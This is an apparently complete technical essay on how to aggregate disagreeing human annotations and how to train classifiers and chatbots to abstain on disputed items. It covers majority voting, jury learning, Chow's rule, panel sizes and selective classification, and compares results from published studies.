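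In one conversation, a user insisted that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot replied kindly and changed the subject to Mount Everest. Most millennial annotators called this unsafe, while older annotators were more likely to accept it. In another conversation, college-educated annotators objected to a suggestion of tea for a cough, while those with less education did not.

The groups' rules explained less of their disagreement with the majority for women, White people, college graduates and Generation Z, each the largest group in its category. This fits the idea that majority voting favours the most numerous group, which in this dataset was women rather than men.

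However, Xu and colleagues found that demographic groups explained little of the disagreement in the same dataset. Both findings can be true, because comparing majority labels can make groups look more different than they are. If 48% of one group and 53% of another call a response unsafe, their majority labels differ, but knowing someone's group hardly helps predict their vote. With groups of about 60 people, a gap of this size could also be due to chance.

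Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the rules of underrepresented groups to the majority's model, so that it flags anything one of these groups would flag. This is a single-flag rule applied to groups instead of annotators, and it has the same weakness. If ten groups each flagged a different 3% of harmless responses, the combined model would flag 30% of them.

Majority voting also has theoretical support. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) examines the demographic parity gap, the difference between groups in how often they receive a given label. If enough annotators are competent, the gap in majority labels approaches the gap in the true labels as the number of annotators grows, so majority voting with many annotators adds almost no bias of its own. But the proof assumes that true labels exist, so it answers the criticism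 only when annotators disagree because some are mistaken, not when they disagree about values.

### What social choice theory would change

Social choice theory studies how to combine people's preferences into a group decision. Bachmann and colleagues propose using it throughout AI development, including for labels. They distinguish annotators from stakeholders, meaning everyone the system affects. Stakeholders might vote on which labels to use, where to collect them and how much to trust each source, even if they never label anything.

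For hard labels, Bachmann and colleagues mention plurality voting (the label with the most votes wins) and majority voting, possibly giving reliable annotators more weight. For soft labels, they suggest rules that choose several winning labels or assign a probability to each. They do not recommend a particular rule or test any on real labels.

With two labels, most standard voting rules simply choose the one with more votes, so replacing majority voting with another of these rules would change nothing for "toxic" and "not toxic". With three labels, the choice can matter. Suppose five annotators rank "hate", "offensive" and "normal" for the same post:

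| Annotators | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | hate | offensive | normal |
| 1 | offensive | hate | normal |
| 2 | normal | offensive | hate |

Under plurality voting, "hate" and "normal" tie with two votes each. But three of the five annotators prefer "offensive" to "hate", and three prefer it to "normal", so a rule that compares the labels in pairs would choose "offensive". That label has the fewest first choices but is nobody's last choice. To use this rule, the developer would have to ask annotators for rankings, which takes longer than asking for one label.

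One of the simplest probabilistic rules is to adopt the label of a randomly chosen annotator, and developers who train on soft labels in effect already do this.

Bachmann and colleagues also discuss proportionality, the principle that a group with a given share of the stakeholders should influence at least that share of the decisions. Majority voting by a large panel violates this principle on the jokes, because the 40% who do not find them toxic lose every time. A proportional rule could label 60 of every 100 jokes "toxic" and 40 "not toxic". A moderation system using that rule would delete some jokes and keep others just like them, which is hard to justify to the people who posted them.

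Proportionality makes more sense when groups care about different items. A small group could then decide the cases that affect it most and have less influence over the others. The news-sharing site's changing jury is a rough version of this idea. It conflicts with anonymity, the principle that a voting rule should ignore who cast each vote. Bachmann and colleagues doubt that anonymity is always appropriate, because AI systems affect some people more than others.

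### Can a predicted juror stand in for a person?

The people on a predicted jury have not read the comment; a model estimates how each would rate it. An average error of 0.61 is large when only one point separates "not toxic" from "slightly toxic", so many individual predictions will put the comment in the wrong category. Combining the predictions cancels some of these errors, and using the median jury protects against a model that is wrong about a few people. Neither helps if the model is wrong about everyone, for example because an insult is too new to appear in the training data. Predicted jurors also cannot explain their votes or persuade one another.

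Gordon and colleagues can answer part of this objection well. A platform cannot ask twelve people about every new comment, and an ordinary classifier also predicts people's votes, without showing whose. This justifies using predicted jurors to moderate comments, but not to build a training set, because a developer can recruit real people for that panel. Even on a platform, the developer can give a sample of comments to a human panel with the same mix of groups and check the predictions separately for each group.

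### Seats for groups whose members disagree

Assigning seats by group can suggest that everyone in a group has the same opinion. Jury learning reduces this risk by modelling individuals and showing where each juror stands within the group. Gordon and colleagues admit, though, that a single median verdict can still hide the differences. Oesterling and colleagues warn against using their group findings to predict what any individual thinks.

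Reserving a seat for a group makes it more likely, but not certain, that the group's view will be represented. If 70% of a group's members recognise a coded insult, one reserved seat has a 70% chance of going to someone who recognises it, and two seats have a 91% chance of including at least one such person.

*The Consensus Trap* objects to demographic categories altogether and recommends matching annotators to items by experience. For a post about disability benefits, the developer would look for people who have claimed them. Gordon and colleagues suggest for future work that annotators be grouped by how they have voted before. The developer could then reserve seats for points of view directly, but would have to avoid giving one to a group of annotators who were only careless.

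### The developer still chooses the seats

Whoever assigns the jury seats can strongly influence the verdict. A developer could try different juries until one gives the answer it wants, and the tool that finds the smallest change that would reverse a verdict would make this easier. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a developer who selects racist jurors will get a racist model, and that a platform might blame the jury for decisions that are the platform's responsibility.

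They reply that developers already make this choice when they accept whatever mix of annotators a dataset has. Jury learning makes the choice visible, so other people can challenge it. They recommend publishing the jury's composition and letting the public try alternatives. They compare this to a Batson challenge, an objection in American courts that a lawyer has removed jurors for an unlawful reason, such as their race. However, a platform would be ruling on a complaint against itself, whereas in court a judge rules on the objection.

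Openness also puts the annotators' privacy at risk. Assigning seats by sexual orientation, for example, requires a record of each annotator's orientation, and someone in a small category may be easy to identify. Publishing how many seats each group has is much safer than publishing the jurors' individual profiles.

Bachmann and colleagues would let stakeholders decide how much weight each group gets, for instance through a council that takes advice from experts. They leave open how to identify the stakeholders, and someone must still choose the council. A developer who cannot set up such a council can at least fix the seats and the quota before seeing any verdicts, and publish both.

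## How can a deadlock be turned into a signal to abstain?

Some items will miss the quota no matter who sits on the panel, and a model trained without them will still answer when given a similar item. To make the model abstain, the developer has to decide how much disagreement is too much, build that limit into the model, and choose what it should do instead of answering.

### Chow's rule

The standard way to set the limit comes from a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a correct answer costs nothing and abstaining costs c. If the likeliest label has probability p, then:

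expected cost of answering = 1 − p

expected cost of abstaining = c

Answering is at least as good as abstaining when 1 − p ≤ c, so the model should answer only if p ≥ 1 − c. With two labels, abstaining makes sense only if c is below 0.5, because a coin toss is right half the time.

Suppose a panel votes 3–2 that a comment is toxic, and c is 0.3. If we treat vote shares as probabilities, "toxic" has a probability of 0.6, below the required 0.7. The model should abstain because answering has an expected loss of 0.4, while abstaining has a loss of 0.3. After a 4–1 vote, the expected loss from answering would be only 0.2, so the model should answer "toxic".

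For a panel of five, Chow's rule therefore sets a quota: unanimity if c is below 0.2, four votes if c is at least 0.2 but below 0.4, and a bare majority if c is 0.4 or more. A developer who requires unanimity treats an abstention as less than a fifth as bad as an error.

The two kinds of error can also have different costs, again M for missing harm and F for a false alarm. If an item is harmful with probability h, answering "harmless" costs hM on average and answering "harmful" costs (1 − h)F, so abstaining is best when:

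c/M < h < 1 − c/F

If M is 5, F is 1 and c is 0.3, the model should abstain whenever h is between 0.06 and 0.7. A panel of five then needs only one "harmful" vote to rule out "harmless", but four to adopt "harmful".

The weak point is the step from vote shares to probabilities. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. This objection is less serious than it sounds because, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, if c is 0.2, the developer only needs to know whether the probability is above 0.8, not whether it is 0.88 or 0.96.

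A more serious problem is that the vote share alone may not show whether the model should abstain, because that can depend on why the panel split. Take a 3–2 vote with c at 0.3. If the five annotators err independently and are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 80% of the time, so the model should answer. If the comment instead divides the whole population 60 to 40, about 40% of people will reject the majority's answer however carefully the panel voted, so the model should abstain.

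### What a small panel can show

Even when the vote share is the right thing to measure, five votes give a poor estimate of it. If 70% of people hold a view, five randomly chosen annotators still agree unanimously 17% of the time (0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵). If 90% hold it, the five annotators split 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵ − 0.1⁵). If a dataset had equally many items of both kinds and a developer marked every split item as disputed, a third of the marked items would be ones on which 90% of people agree.

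A larger panel makes these mistakes rarer. The table assumes that the developer calls an item settled if at least 80% of the panel agrees, which corresponds to c = 0.2:

| Votes per item | Items with 70% agreement that look settled | Items with 90% agreement that look disputed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 56% | 8% |
| 10 | 38% | 7% |
| 20 | 24% | 4% |
| 50 | 8% | 1% |
| 100 | 2% | 0.1% |

ChaosNLI allows a check on real data, because 100 new annotators judged each of 1,599 sentence pairs on which exactly three of five earlier annotators had agreed. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (Jiang and de Marneffe, 2022) gives examples of the results. One 3–2 vote became 97–3. Another became 45–52, with three votes for the remaining label, so the original majority lost. About 18% of the pairs had a label with more than 80 votes, while in 38% no label reached 60. Most of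 the close votes reflected real disagreement, but in nearly one in five pairs the disagreement largely disappeared. The new annotators had also passed stricter screening, which may explain some of the change.

The number of votes needed depends on what the developer wants the model to learn. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, trained a model on random samples of 3 to 100 ChaosNLI votes per item. With ten votes, the model achieved 87–95% of the possible improvement in matching the vote shares, but it needed 20 to 50 to learn which items people dispute. A few votes give a fair estimate of the largest share, but estimating the smaller shares, which also determine how disputed an item is, takes more. Kohli expects the exact numbers to differ on other tasks. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026), which measures how far annotators divide into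 opposing camps, found little benefit beyond 20 annotators per item.

Collecting twenty votes on every item would be expensive, so some projects add votes only where they seem useful. In *What's Mine becomes Yours* (2024), a dataset of paraphrases in news interviews, every item received at least three votes, and those with high disagreement received up to 15, for an overall average of nine. However, a dispute often goes unnoticed with only three votes. If 70% of people hold a view, the first three annotators agree 37% of the time, and the item never gets a fourth vote.

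Developers can also use a model to choose which items get extra votes. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) found that an item's text predicts disagreement moderately well, and so recommends assigning more annotators to items that are likely to split them. But its models often underestimated disagreement on the items that divided people most. A developer using either method should also collect extra votes on a random sample of the items that look settled, to estimate how many are actually disputed.

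### Making "disputed" a label of its own

The most direct way to build in abstention is to add "disputed" to the list of labels. Jiang and de Marneffe did this for sentence pairs with the ordinary labels "follows", "contradicts" and "neither". They called the extra label "Complicated":

1. Give an item an ordinary label if more than 80 of 100 annotators chose that label or, where there are only five votes, if all five did.
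2. Label the item "Complicated" if no label has 60 of 100 votes, or if two labels have at least two of five votes each.
3. Leave out the items in between, including those with a 4–1 vote.
4. Train an ordinary classifier with four possible answers instead of three.

This approach needs several votes per item but no special training method. Its main weakness is that disputed items have little in common. One pair may contain a vague word, another may lack context, and a third may expose a gap in the guidelines. Jiang and de Marneffe found that the model confused "Complicated" with other labels more than it confused those labels with one another, which they attribute to this mixture of causes. The training labels also depend on the cutoffs, so a developer who later changes c has to relabel the items and train again.

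The extra label also hides which answers people were split between. Jiang and de Marneffe therefore trained a second model that predicts separately whether each ordinary label applies, counting a label as present if at least 20 of 100 annotators had chosen it. This model can predict a split between "follows" and "neither". The change makes no difference when there are only two labels, such as "toxic" and "not toxic", because there is only one way to split.

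### Training on vote shares and setting a threshold

A developer can instead leave the labels as they are and decide after training when the model should abstain:

1. Train the model on soft labels.
2. Run it on items that were not in the training data, and sort them by the probability it gives to its likeliest label.
3. Choose a threshold. This can be 1 − c, or whatever value produces an acceptable error rate or coverage on those items.
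4. In use, let the model answer only when its probability reaches the threshold.

The developer can now change the threshold without retraining. *When should we trust the annotation?* (Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to identifying molecules. It also describes how to choose a threshold with a statistical guarantee that the error rate among answered items stays below a limit. If a single threshold is fixed in advance and the model answers 59 test items without a mistake, the developer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%, because a model with a 5% error rate would get all 59 right slightly less than 5% of the time (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.049). Comparing many thresholds requires more test items, and the guarantee no longer holds if users later submit items that differ from the test items.

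Abstention works only if the model is less certain about disputed items than about settled ones. A model's probabilities can be accurate on average without meeting this condition. For example, if a model is right on 70% of all items and gives every answer a probability of 70%, its probabilities are accurate on average but don't show when to abstain. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) explains why correcting the probabilities cannot by itself repair a bad ranking of items by certainty.

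Soft labels can produce a milder version of this problem. In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) trained models to detect sexism in Arabic YouTube comments, using three votes per comment. In most comparisons, soft labels brought predictions closer to the vote shares on disputed comments but further from them on unanimous ones, as would be expected if the models had become less certain about everything.

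Training on real votes still makes a model's uncertainty correlate better with human disagreement than label smoothing does. Label smoothing is a cheap alternative that takes the majority label and spreads a fixed amount of its probability over all the labels, in the same way for every item. Kohli tried five strengths of smoothing and found correlations between 0.45 and 0.49, compared with 0.64 for soft labels from 100 annotators.

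In experiments with images, *Same Target, Different Basins* found that when each item had only a few votes, training on individual votes as hard labels worked better than training on the share of votes each label received. The two methods worked equally well when all the votes were available.

A low probability can also mean that the model lacks knowledge. A comment in an unfamiliar dialect may get a probability of 0.6 even though all speakers of the dialect would agree about it. *CHASE* (Jhawar, Geng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by training a separate component to decide when to abstain. The component's training target is 1 if the model's answer is wrong, 0.62 if the answer is right but the evidence was insufficient, and 0 if the answer is right and the evidence was clear. The researchers knew which cases had insufficient evidence because a simulator had generated them. An annotation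 project would have to use split votes as a substitute, and votes from a small panel are noisy.

### Predicting how people would split

A third design leaves the classifier alone and trains a second model to predict disagreement. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2018), in *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, developed it to find patients whose eye photographs doctors would grade differently:

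1. Give each item a disagreement score, for example 1 minus the sum of the squared vote shares. This is the probability that two votes drawn at random, with replacement, will differ. It is 0 for a 5–0 vote, 0.32 for 4–1 and 0.48 for 3–2.
2. Train the second model to predict the score from the item alone.
3. Use the classifier's answer unless the predicted score is above a limit.

Raghu and colleagues trained a model to predict the disagreement score directly, and in tests it did better than calculating the score from a classifier's probabilities. They also proved that the calculated score overstates disagreement when the annotators saw information that the classifier does not have. Suppose annotators read a comment together with the conversation around it, but the classifier is given only the comment. In half of the conversations everyone finds the comment toxic, and in the other half nobody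 does. The classifier will learn a probability of 50%, which looks like the greatest possible dispute. A model trained on the disagreement scores will correctly learn that people never disagree about this comment.

Such a predictor still cannot determine which label is right. If a developer used it alone, the classifier's label for this comment would be a guess and would be wrong half of the time, so the system also needs a confidence threshold.

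The method requires several votes per item but, as *Venire* (2024) notes, no record of who cast them. *Venire*, which describes a system for sending difficult moderation cases to a panel, also mentions an earlier model that predicted whether at least nine of ten people would vote for the same answer. In effect, that model predicted deadlock under a supermajority rule.

Scores from small panels are noisy and, on average, too low. With n votes, the average score is 1 − 1/n of its true value, so it is 20% too low with five votes and 50% too low with two. The developer can correct the average by multiplying each score by n/(n − 1). This correction matters most when panels differ in size, because without it, items with fewer votes will seem less disputed.

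*Everyone's Voice Matters* (2023) argues that disagreement depends on who voted as well as on the text, so it uses both the text and the annotators' demographic details to predict it. Asking a language model to predict how a panel would vote may be unreliable. In one example from *Bridging the Gap* (2025), two of five annotators had voted yes, but the model predicted five no votes. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) suggests that this happens because these models are trained to predict the majority label.

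*Crowd-Calibrator* (Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2024) combines a predictor of people's votes with an ordinary classifier. It abstains when the two give very different probabilities, for example when the classifier puts the probability that a comment is hateful at 95% but the predictor estimates that only 60% of people would call it hateful. If both give 60%, the system labels the comment even though people are divided. Khurana and colleagues therefore also tested a version that counts the classifier's uncertainty as a reason to abstain.

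This design needs much more data than most projects have. Khurana and colleagues trained the predictor either on items with about 100 votes each or on individual annotators who had each labelled more than 2,000 items. They adopted this design because soft labels from panels of up to five annotators had not generally made their classifier less confident on disputed items.

### Teaching a language model to decline or set out both sides

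A classifier can abstain by withholding a label, but a chatbot has to write something. The developer can train it on examples of what to write:

1. Choose prompts on which the panel deadlocked, along with similar prompts on which it agreed.
2. For each deadlocked prompt, write an answer that declines to take a position or explains what each side thinks and why. For the others, write an ordinary answer.
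3. Train the model on both kinds.
4. Test it on new prompts of both kinds, to see whether it also hedges where people agree.

Step 2 also needs reasons, which the votes don't include. Someone has to write each side's case, ideally someone who holds that view. The prompts on which people agreed are just as necessary. Without them, the model may learn to give two-sided answers to every question about religion or vaccines, including those with a clear factual answer.

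*Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a threshold outside the model with two ways to train a model to decline factual questions. One training method tests the model on the training questions and replaces its wrong answers with "I don't know". These labels take considerable resources to collect and become outdated as the model improves. The other method rewards the model during training, with +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer.

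The rewards imply a version of Chow's rule. An answer with probability p of being right gets an average reward of 2p − 1, so the model does best by answering whenever p is above one half. For it to abstain below 0.7, the threshold in Chow's rule when c is 0.3, the reward for abstaining would have to be 0.4. But when Zhang and colleagues retrained the model with different rewards for abstaining, the share of questions it answered barely changed. They recommend training the model only to answer well and using an adjustable threshold to decide when it abstains.

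Their questions each had a reference answer, which a disputed item lacks. A developer could instead score each answer against the vote of a randomly chosen annotator, so that p becomes the share of annotators who agree with it. But a threshold can only block an answer, so a developer who wants a two-sided answer must also train the model to write one, or at least instruct it to write one whenever its confidence is too low.

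### What the model should do instead of answering

None of these designs shows why the panel split, but the best response depends on the reason. For example, if the split came only from careless mistakes, the model should give the correct answer rather than abstain.

A deadlock can arise because annotators lack information. One of Jiang and de Marneffe's sentence pairs describes a man nodding after someone calls an idea absurd. Asked whether this means he agrees, 63 annotators thought it did and 35 thought one could not tell. All of them may have been equally unsure, and reading the next page might have settled the question. In such cases the model should look for more evidence if the expected benefit is large enough. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) shows that a source of information is worth consulting exactly when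 it is expected to reduce the loss by more than its fee.

Suppose a model is 60% sure of its answer, and the penalties are 1 for a wrong answer, 0.3 for abstaining and 0.1 for looking something up. If the search would make the model 95% sure, searching and then answering has an expected penalty of 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15, which is better than abstaining immediately. If the search would change nothing, the model would still abstain, for a total penalty of 0.4.

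**Ambiguity.** In another pair, the first statement is that a place "only holds" about 40,000 people, and the second is that it doesn't hold many. Three annotators answered that the second follows from the first, and two that it contradicts it. All five may have been certain, because 40,000 is a small capacity for some stadiums but a large number of people. Asking what the speaker is comparing the place with would help more than gathering more evidence about it. A chatbot can ask the user, and the same calculation applies, with the user's time replacing the fee. A classifier can't ask anyone, but *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) proposes generating a clarified version for each possible meaning and classifying each one separately.

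When people disagree because their values conflict, as with the jokes that 60% of people find toxic, neither a search nor a question will produce agreement. A chatbot asked about such a joke can explain that people disagree, and why. This is not always right, because one side may rest on a factual error or a prejudice that the developer has good reason not to present as a respectable opinion. A moderation system can't respond this way, because the joke must be either deleted or left up. If the system abstains, a moderator has to choose, and has no better way to reconcile the two sides.

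Abstaining also favors one side when annotators disagree about whether the chatbot should refuse a request. A model that abstains on such a request has refused it, which is the outcome some of the annotators wanted. Abstention here is a default label, like the acquittal that follows when too few Scottish jurors vote to convict.

A single "abstain" label does not distinguish between these cases. Suppose annotators split over whether two medicines are safe to take together because none of them was a pharmacist. A model that has learned to set out both sides of every deadlock would present this factual question as a matter of opinion. A model that has learned to search for evidence instead would waste time doing so when the dispute is about a joke.

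The developer needs to record the reason for each deadlock in order to train a different response for each reason. The cheapest way is to replace the "unsure" button with several, such as "I don't know enough" and "this could mean two things". Annotators who disagree about values will rarely press either, because they are sure of their answers. The developer can also send a deadlocked item to new panels, first with the missing facts added and then with the wording clarified. If annotators agree after either change, the developer knows what caused the deadlock and which response to train. If they remain divided after both, the most likely cause is a conflict of values.

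Statistical models can help somewhat without new votes. *NUTMEG* (2025) estimates how reliable each annotator is while allowing different groups to have different correct answers, so it can separate careless votes from consistent disagreement between groups. It requires each annotator's group as an input. When people in the same group hold different values, it tends to treat the minority's votes as errors.

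## Do models that abstain on disputed items do better?

A model that withholds its least certain answers usually makes fewer mistakes on the rest. Results so far are mixed on whether information about human disagreement is a better guide to which answers to withhold than the model's own confidence.

### Abstaining when the model and the crowd differ

Khurana and colleagues built Crowd-Calibrator because soft labels from small panels had not reliably made their model less confident about disputed posts. They had trained RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, on HateXplain, which has three votes per post, and on another hate speech dataset with one to five. At a threshold strict enough for 95% accuracy, the version trained on soft labels could answer 32% of the test posts, while the version trained on majority labels could answer 48%.

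Crowd-Calibrator abstains when the output of a base model trained on majority labels is too far from an estimate of how people would vote. For hate speech, the researchers estimated the votes by combining small models of 24 annotators from other datasets. For textual inference (how two sentences are related), they trained a single model on ChaosNLI's 100 votes per item.

Distance alone misses a dispute when the model is as divided as the crowd, so Khurana and colleagues added the entropy of the base model's probabilities, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 for a certain answer and 0.69 for even odds. The table uses one of the distances they tried, which with two labels is simply the difference between the two probabilities:

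| Base model: "hateful" | Crowd estimate: "hateful" | Distance | Distance plus entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.67 |

With a limit of 0.2 on distance alone, the system would answer the first and third posts. With a limit of 0.5 on the sum, it would answer only the first.

The researchers compared Crowd-Calibrator with a plain confidence threshold on the base model. For hate speech, they also tested a method in which a second model learns to predict whether the first one is right. The table shows the share of items each method could answer at a required level of accuracy:

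| Task and required accuracy | Confidence threshold | Learned error predictor | Crowd-Calibrator with entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, 85% | 87.6% | 86.8% | 87.3% |
| Hate speech, 90% | 69.3% | 68.7% | 69.8% |
| Hate speech, 95% | 48.4% | 47.8% | 46.4% |
| Textual inference, 80% | 62.4% | not tested | 76.0% |
| Textual inference, 90% | 8.5% | not tested | 35.6% |

Estimating the crowd made almost no difference for hate speech but a large difference for textual inference. The inference test had only 312 items, though, and some of the gain may come from extra data, because the crowd estimate was trained on other ChaosNLI items while the base model was trained only on majority labels from older datasets. The entropy term also accounted for part of the gain. Without it, the same version could answer 71.3% of the inference items at 80% accuracy.

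Crowd-Calibrator did better than the plain threshold on three hate speech datasets that the base model had not trained on. The largest gain was on HateCheck, a set of test cases designed to expose weaknesses in hate speech detectors, where average accuracy across all levels of coverage rose from 57% to 73%. However, the researchers report results for the group of annotators that worked best on each dataset, and a developer could not identify that group without labels for the new data.

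### Abstaining when annotators agree too little

*RA-DPO* uses agreement more directly, both in training and in deciding when to abstain. In training, the model learns to favour the majority's label, and posts on which at least five of six annotators agreed appear twice. After training, each post gets a reliability score, and the model abstains if the score is too low:

R = α · confidence + β · agreement + γ · (1 − word uncertainty)

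Confidence is the probability the model gives its answer, and agreement is the share of annotators who chose the majority label. Word uncertainty reflects how unsure a separate model was when it rated individual words. The researchers set the weights by how well each part predicted whether the model's answer was correct. For GPT-4o, a 2024 model, the weights were 0.146 for confidence, 0.827 for agreement and 0.027 for word uncertainty, so the score consists mostly of agreement.

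The main experiment used EXIST 2023, a set of 6,920 English and Spanish posts that six annotators each judged for sexism. The table compares RA-DPO with ordinary fine-tuning of the same model on the 692 test posts:

| Which posts the model answers | Accuracy, ordinary fine-tuning | Accuracy, RA-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 82.2% | 82.8% |
| Half, by its own confidence | 95.1% | 87.9% |
| Half, by the score with real agreement | 96.5% | 96.2% |
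| Half, by the score with predicted agreement | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Half, by the score without agreement | 88.2% | 85.3% |

Nobody has voted on a new post, so a deployed system must predict agreement from the text. The researchers' predictions had a correlation of only 0.35 with real agreement. Among the methods that need no votes on the new post, the simplest was the most accurate. It used an ordinarily fine-tuned model that abstained when its own confidence fell below a threshold. When the researchers repeated the experiment with two smaller models on two datasets, confidence alone also beat the full score for the RA-DPO models in all four cases.

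Even the 96% is weaker evidence than it seems, because the majority label counts as the correct answer and scores are higher on posts with a large majority. Most of the fine-tuned models were right on 91–94% of test posts where at least five annotators agreed, compared with 63–67% of the others. Leaving out the more disputed posts therefore raises accuracy regardless of what the model has learned about its own limits.

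Answering half of the posts is also just a convenient point for comparison. When the researchers chose a threshold by balancing accuracy against coverage, RA-DPO answered 99.1% of the posts and was right on 83.5% of them.

### Better answers or better abstention?

Language models can also learn during training to decline questions, and those that do often make fewer mistakes than a model with a threshold. Zhang and colleagues investigated why, and they recommended the threshold in their 2026 comparison of these methods.

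Researchers first had to compare models at equal coverage, meaning the same share of questions answered. A model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy is not necessarily better at abstaining than one that answers 80% with 90% accuracy, because the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% it was surest of. At equal coverage, a model can make fewer errors by getting more answers right or by withholding more of the answers that would have been wrong.

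Suppose a model would get 400 of 1,000 questions wrong, and a threshold withholds 400 answers, of which 84% would have been wrong. That leaves 64 errors among 600 answers, or 10.7%. If training then helps the model get 30 more of those 600 right without changing how well it chooses what to withhold, the error rate still falls to 5.7%.

Zhang and colleagues found roughly this pattern across three models and three sets of factual questions. When a model trained to abstain withheld an answer, the original model would have been wrong 84.3% of the time. That figure was only 59.5% when answers were withheld using a threshold on the original model's word probabilities, but 84.6% when the threshold was based on whether several sampled answers meant the same thing. The trained model's remaining advantage came from better answers, with a net gain equal to about 5% of the questions it answered.

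Every question in these experiments had a reference answer. If people split 60 to 40 on a joke, no training can produce an answer that more than 60% of them accept, so choosing when to abstain probably matters more on such items. The experiment still shows why a lower error rate is weak evidence that a model has learned when to abstain.

### Scoring without an agreed answer

Accuracy against majority labels measures whether a model can predict the majority, but not whether it should have answered. A model that could predict exactly how a large panel voted would match every majority label, even after a 51–49 vote, so abstaining would never improve its accuracy.

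*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) shows that the usual test of a model's confidence has the same flaw. To pass, a model must be right on 60% of the items where it gives its answer a probability of 0.6. The researchers applied the test to an imaginary classifier whose probabilities equal the vote shares in ChaosNLI. After a 60–40 vote, this classifier gives the winning label a probability of 0.6, but the test always counts that label as correct, so the classifier is scored as underconfident. Its calibration error was 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of a real model. A standard adjustment cut the real model's error to 0.03 but reduced its average distance from the votes only from 0.26 to 0.22.

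Baan and colleagues recommend measuring the distance to the vote shares instead. This shows how well a model predicts the crowd's votes, but not whether it was right to abstain. One way to assess abstention is to penalize each answer by the share of people who reject it and each abstention by a fixed amount, as in Chow's rule. Khurana and colleagues treat correctness similarly, describing a label as one sample from the crowd's opinions.

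Suppose that 95% of people agree on half of the items and 60% agree on the other half. A model always gives the larger group's answer when it answers, and abstaining costs 0.3:

| What the model does | Average cost, judged by a large panel's majority | Average cost, judged by a random person |
|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 0 | 0.225 |
| Abstains on the disputed half | 0.150 | 0.175 |
| Abstains on a random half | 0.150 | 0.263 |

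Abstaining on disputed items is the best policy when answers are judged against the label of a randomly chosen person, and abstaining at random is the worst. If the majority label is the standard instead, abstaining only makes results worse, and abstaining on disputed items is no better than abstaining at random.

This score works only if the votes reflect what people think. If a split comes from careless errors, which *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) treats as a separate source of disagreement, the score would penalise a model for giving the correct answer.

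The score also needs more votes per item than most datasets have, because small panels understate disagreement. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) addresses this bias for emotion labels.

A model can also answer and report the dispute. Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, train a language model to give a label, a reason and a confidence between 0.5 and 1. Part of the reward depends on how closely the confidence matches the votes. After a 3–2 vote for "offensive", that part is 1 for answering "offensive" with a confidence of 0.6, but 0.7 with a confidence of 0.9. Answering "not offensive" with a confidence of 0.55 scores 0.85, so this part of the reward can be higher for a hesitant minority answer than for an overconfident majority one.

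In tests on sarcasm, sentiment and offensiveness, Lu and colleagues' method brought the model's confidence closer to the votes without making its labels less accurate. Users of such a model can choose their own threshold, though an automatic moderation system still has to apply one.

### Who gets fewer answers

Disputes are more common for some kinds of items than others, so abstentions are too. In HateXplain, annotators disagreed on 67.9% of offensive posts and 35.5% of normal ones, according to *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*. A model that abstained on every disputed post would leave about two-thirds of offensive posts without an answer.

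*RA-DPO* reports a similar pattern. When the model answered half of the posts, it abstained on 59–66% of the posts in each category of sexism and on none of the 143 posts without a category. The zero is partly a result of how posts were categorized, because a post had no category only if no annotator had assigned one, and annotators almost certainly voted unanimously on such a post.

One reply is that answers are least reliable on these posts. In the HateXplain study, a model that predicted each annotator's vote separately was right on only 24.5% of the disputed offensive posts. Withholding labels that are mostly wrong may be better than giving them, as long as someone then reviews the posts.

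Abstention can also make the remaining answers worse for some groups. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested confidence thresholds on five datasets, including one of toxic comments. Average accuracy rose on all five as the models abstained more. For the group on which each model was least accurate, the results were much worse:

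- In photos of faces labelled by hair colour, accuracy for this group fell as the model abstained more.
- For toxic comments, chest X-rays and photos of birds, it sometimes rose slightly and sometimes fell.
- For pairs of sentences, it rose from 65% to 75% when the model answered half of the items, while accuracy for the next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%.

Abstaining can lower accuracy because a model may be most confident where it relies on a misleading shortcut. Suppose a model has learned that comments about religion are rarely toxic. Of 100 toxic comments about religion, it gets 40 right, 10 of them confidently, and 60 wrong, 40 of them confidently. If it answers only when confident, its accuracy on the comments it answers is 20%, down from 40% on all 100. Jones and colleagues prove more generally that if a group's confident errors and confident successes follow a common symmetric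 pattern, abstaining helps the group when the model is right on more than half of its items and harms it when the model is right on fewer than half.

*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) explains that the burden often falls on under-represented groups because models tend to be least certain about them. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, measured the resulting gap in coverage on photos of birds against land or water. With a single threshold meant to have models answer 80% of the photos, three models answered photos from the least-served group 13 to 22 percentage points less often than average.

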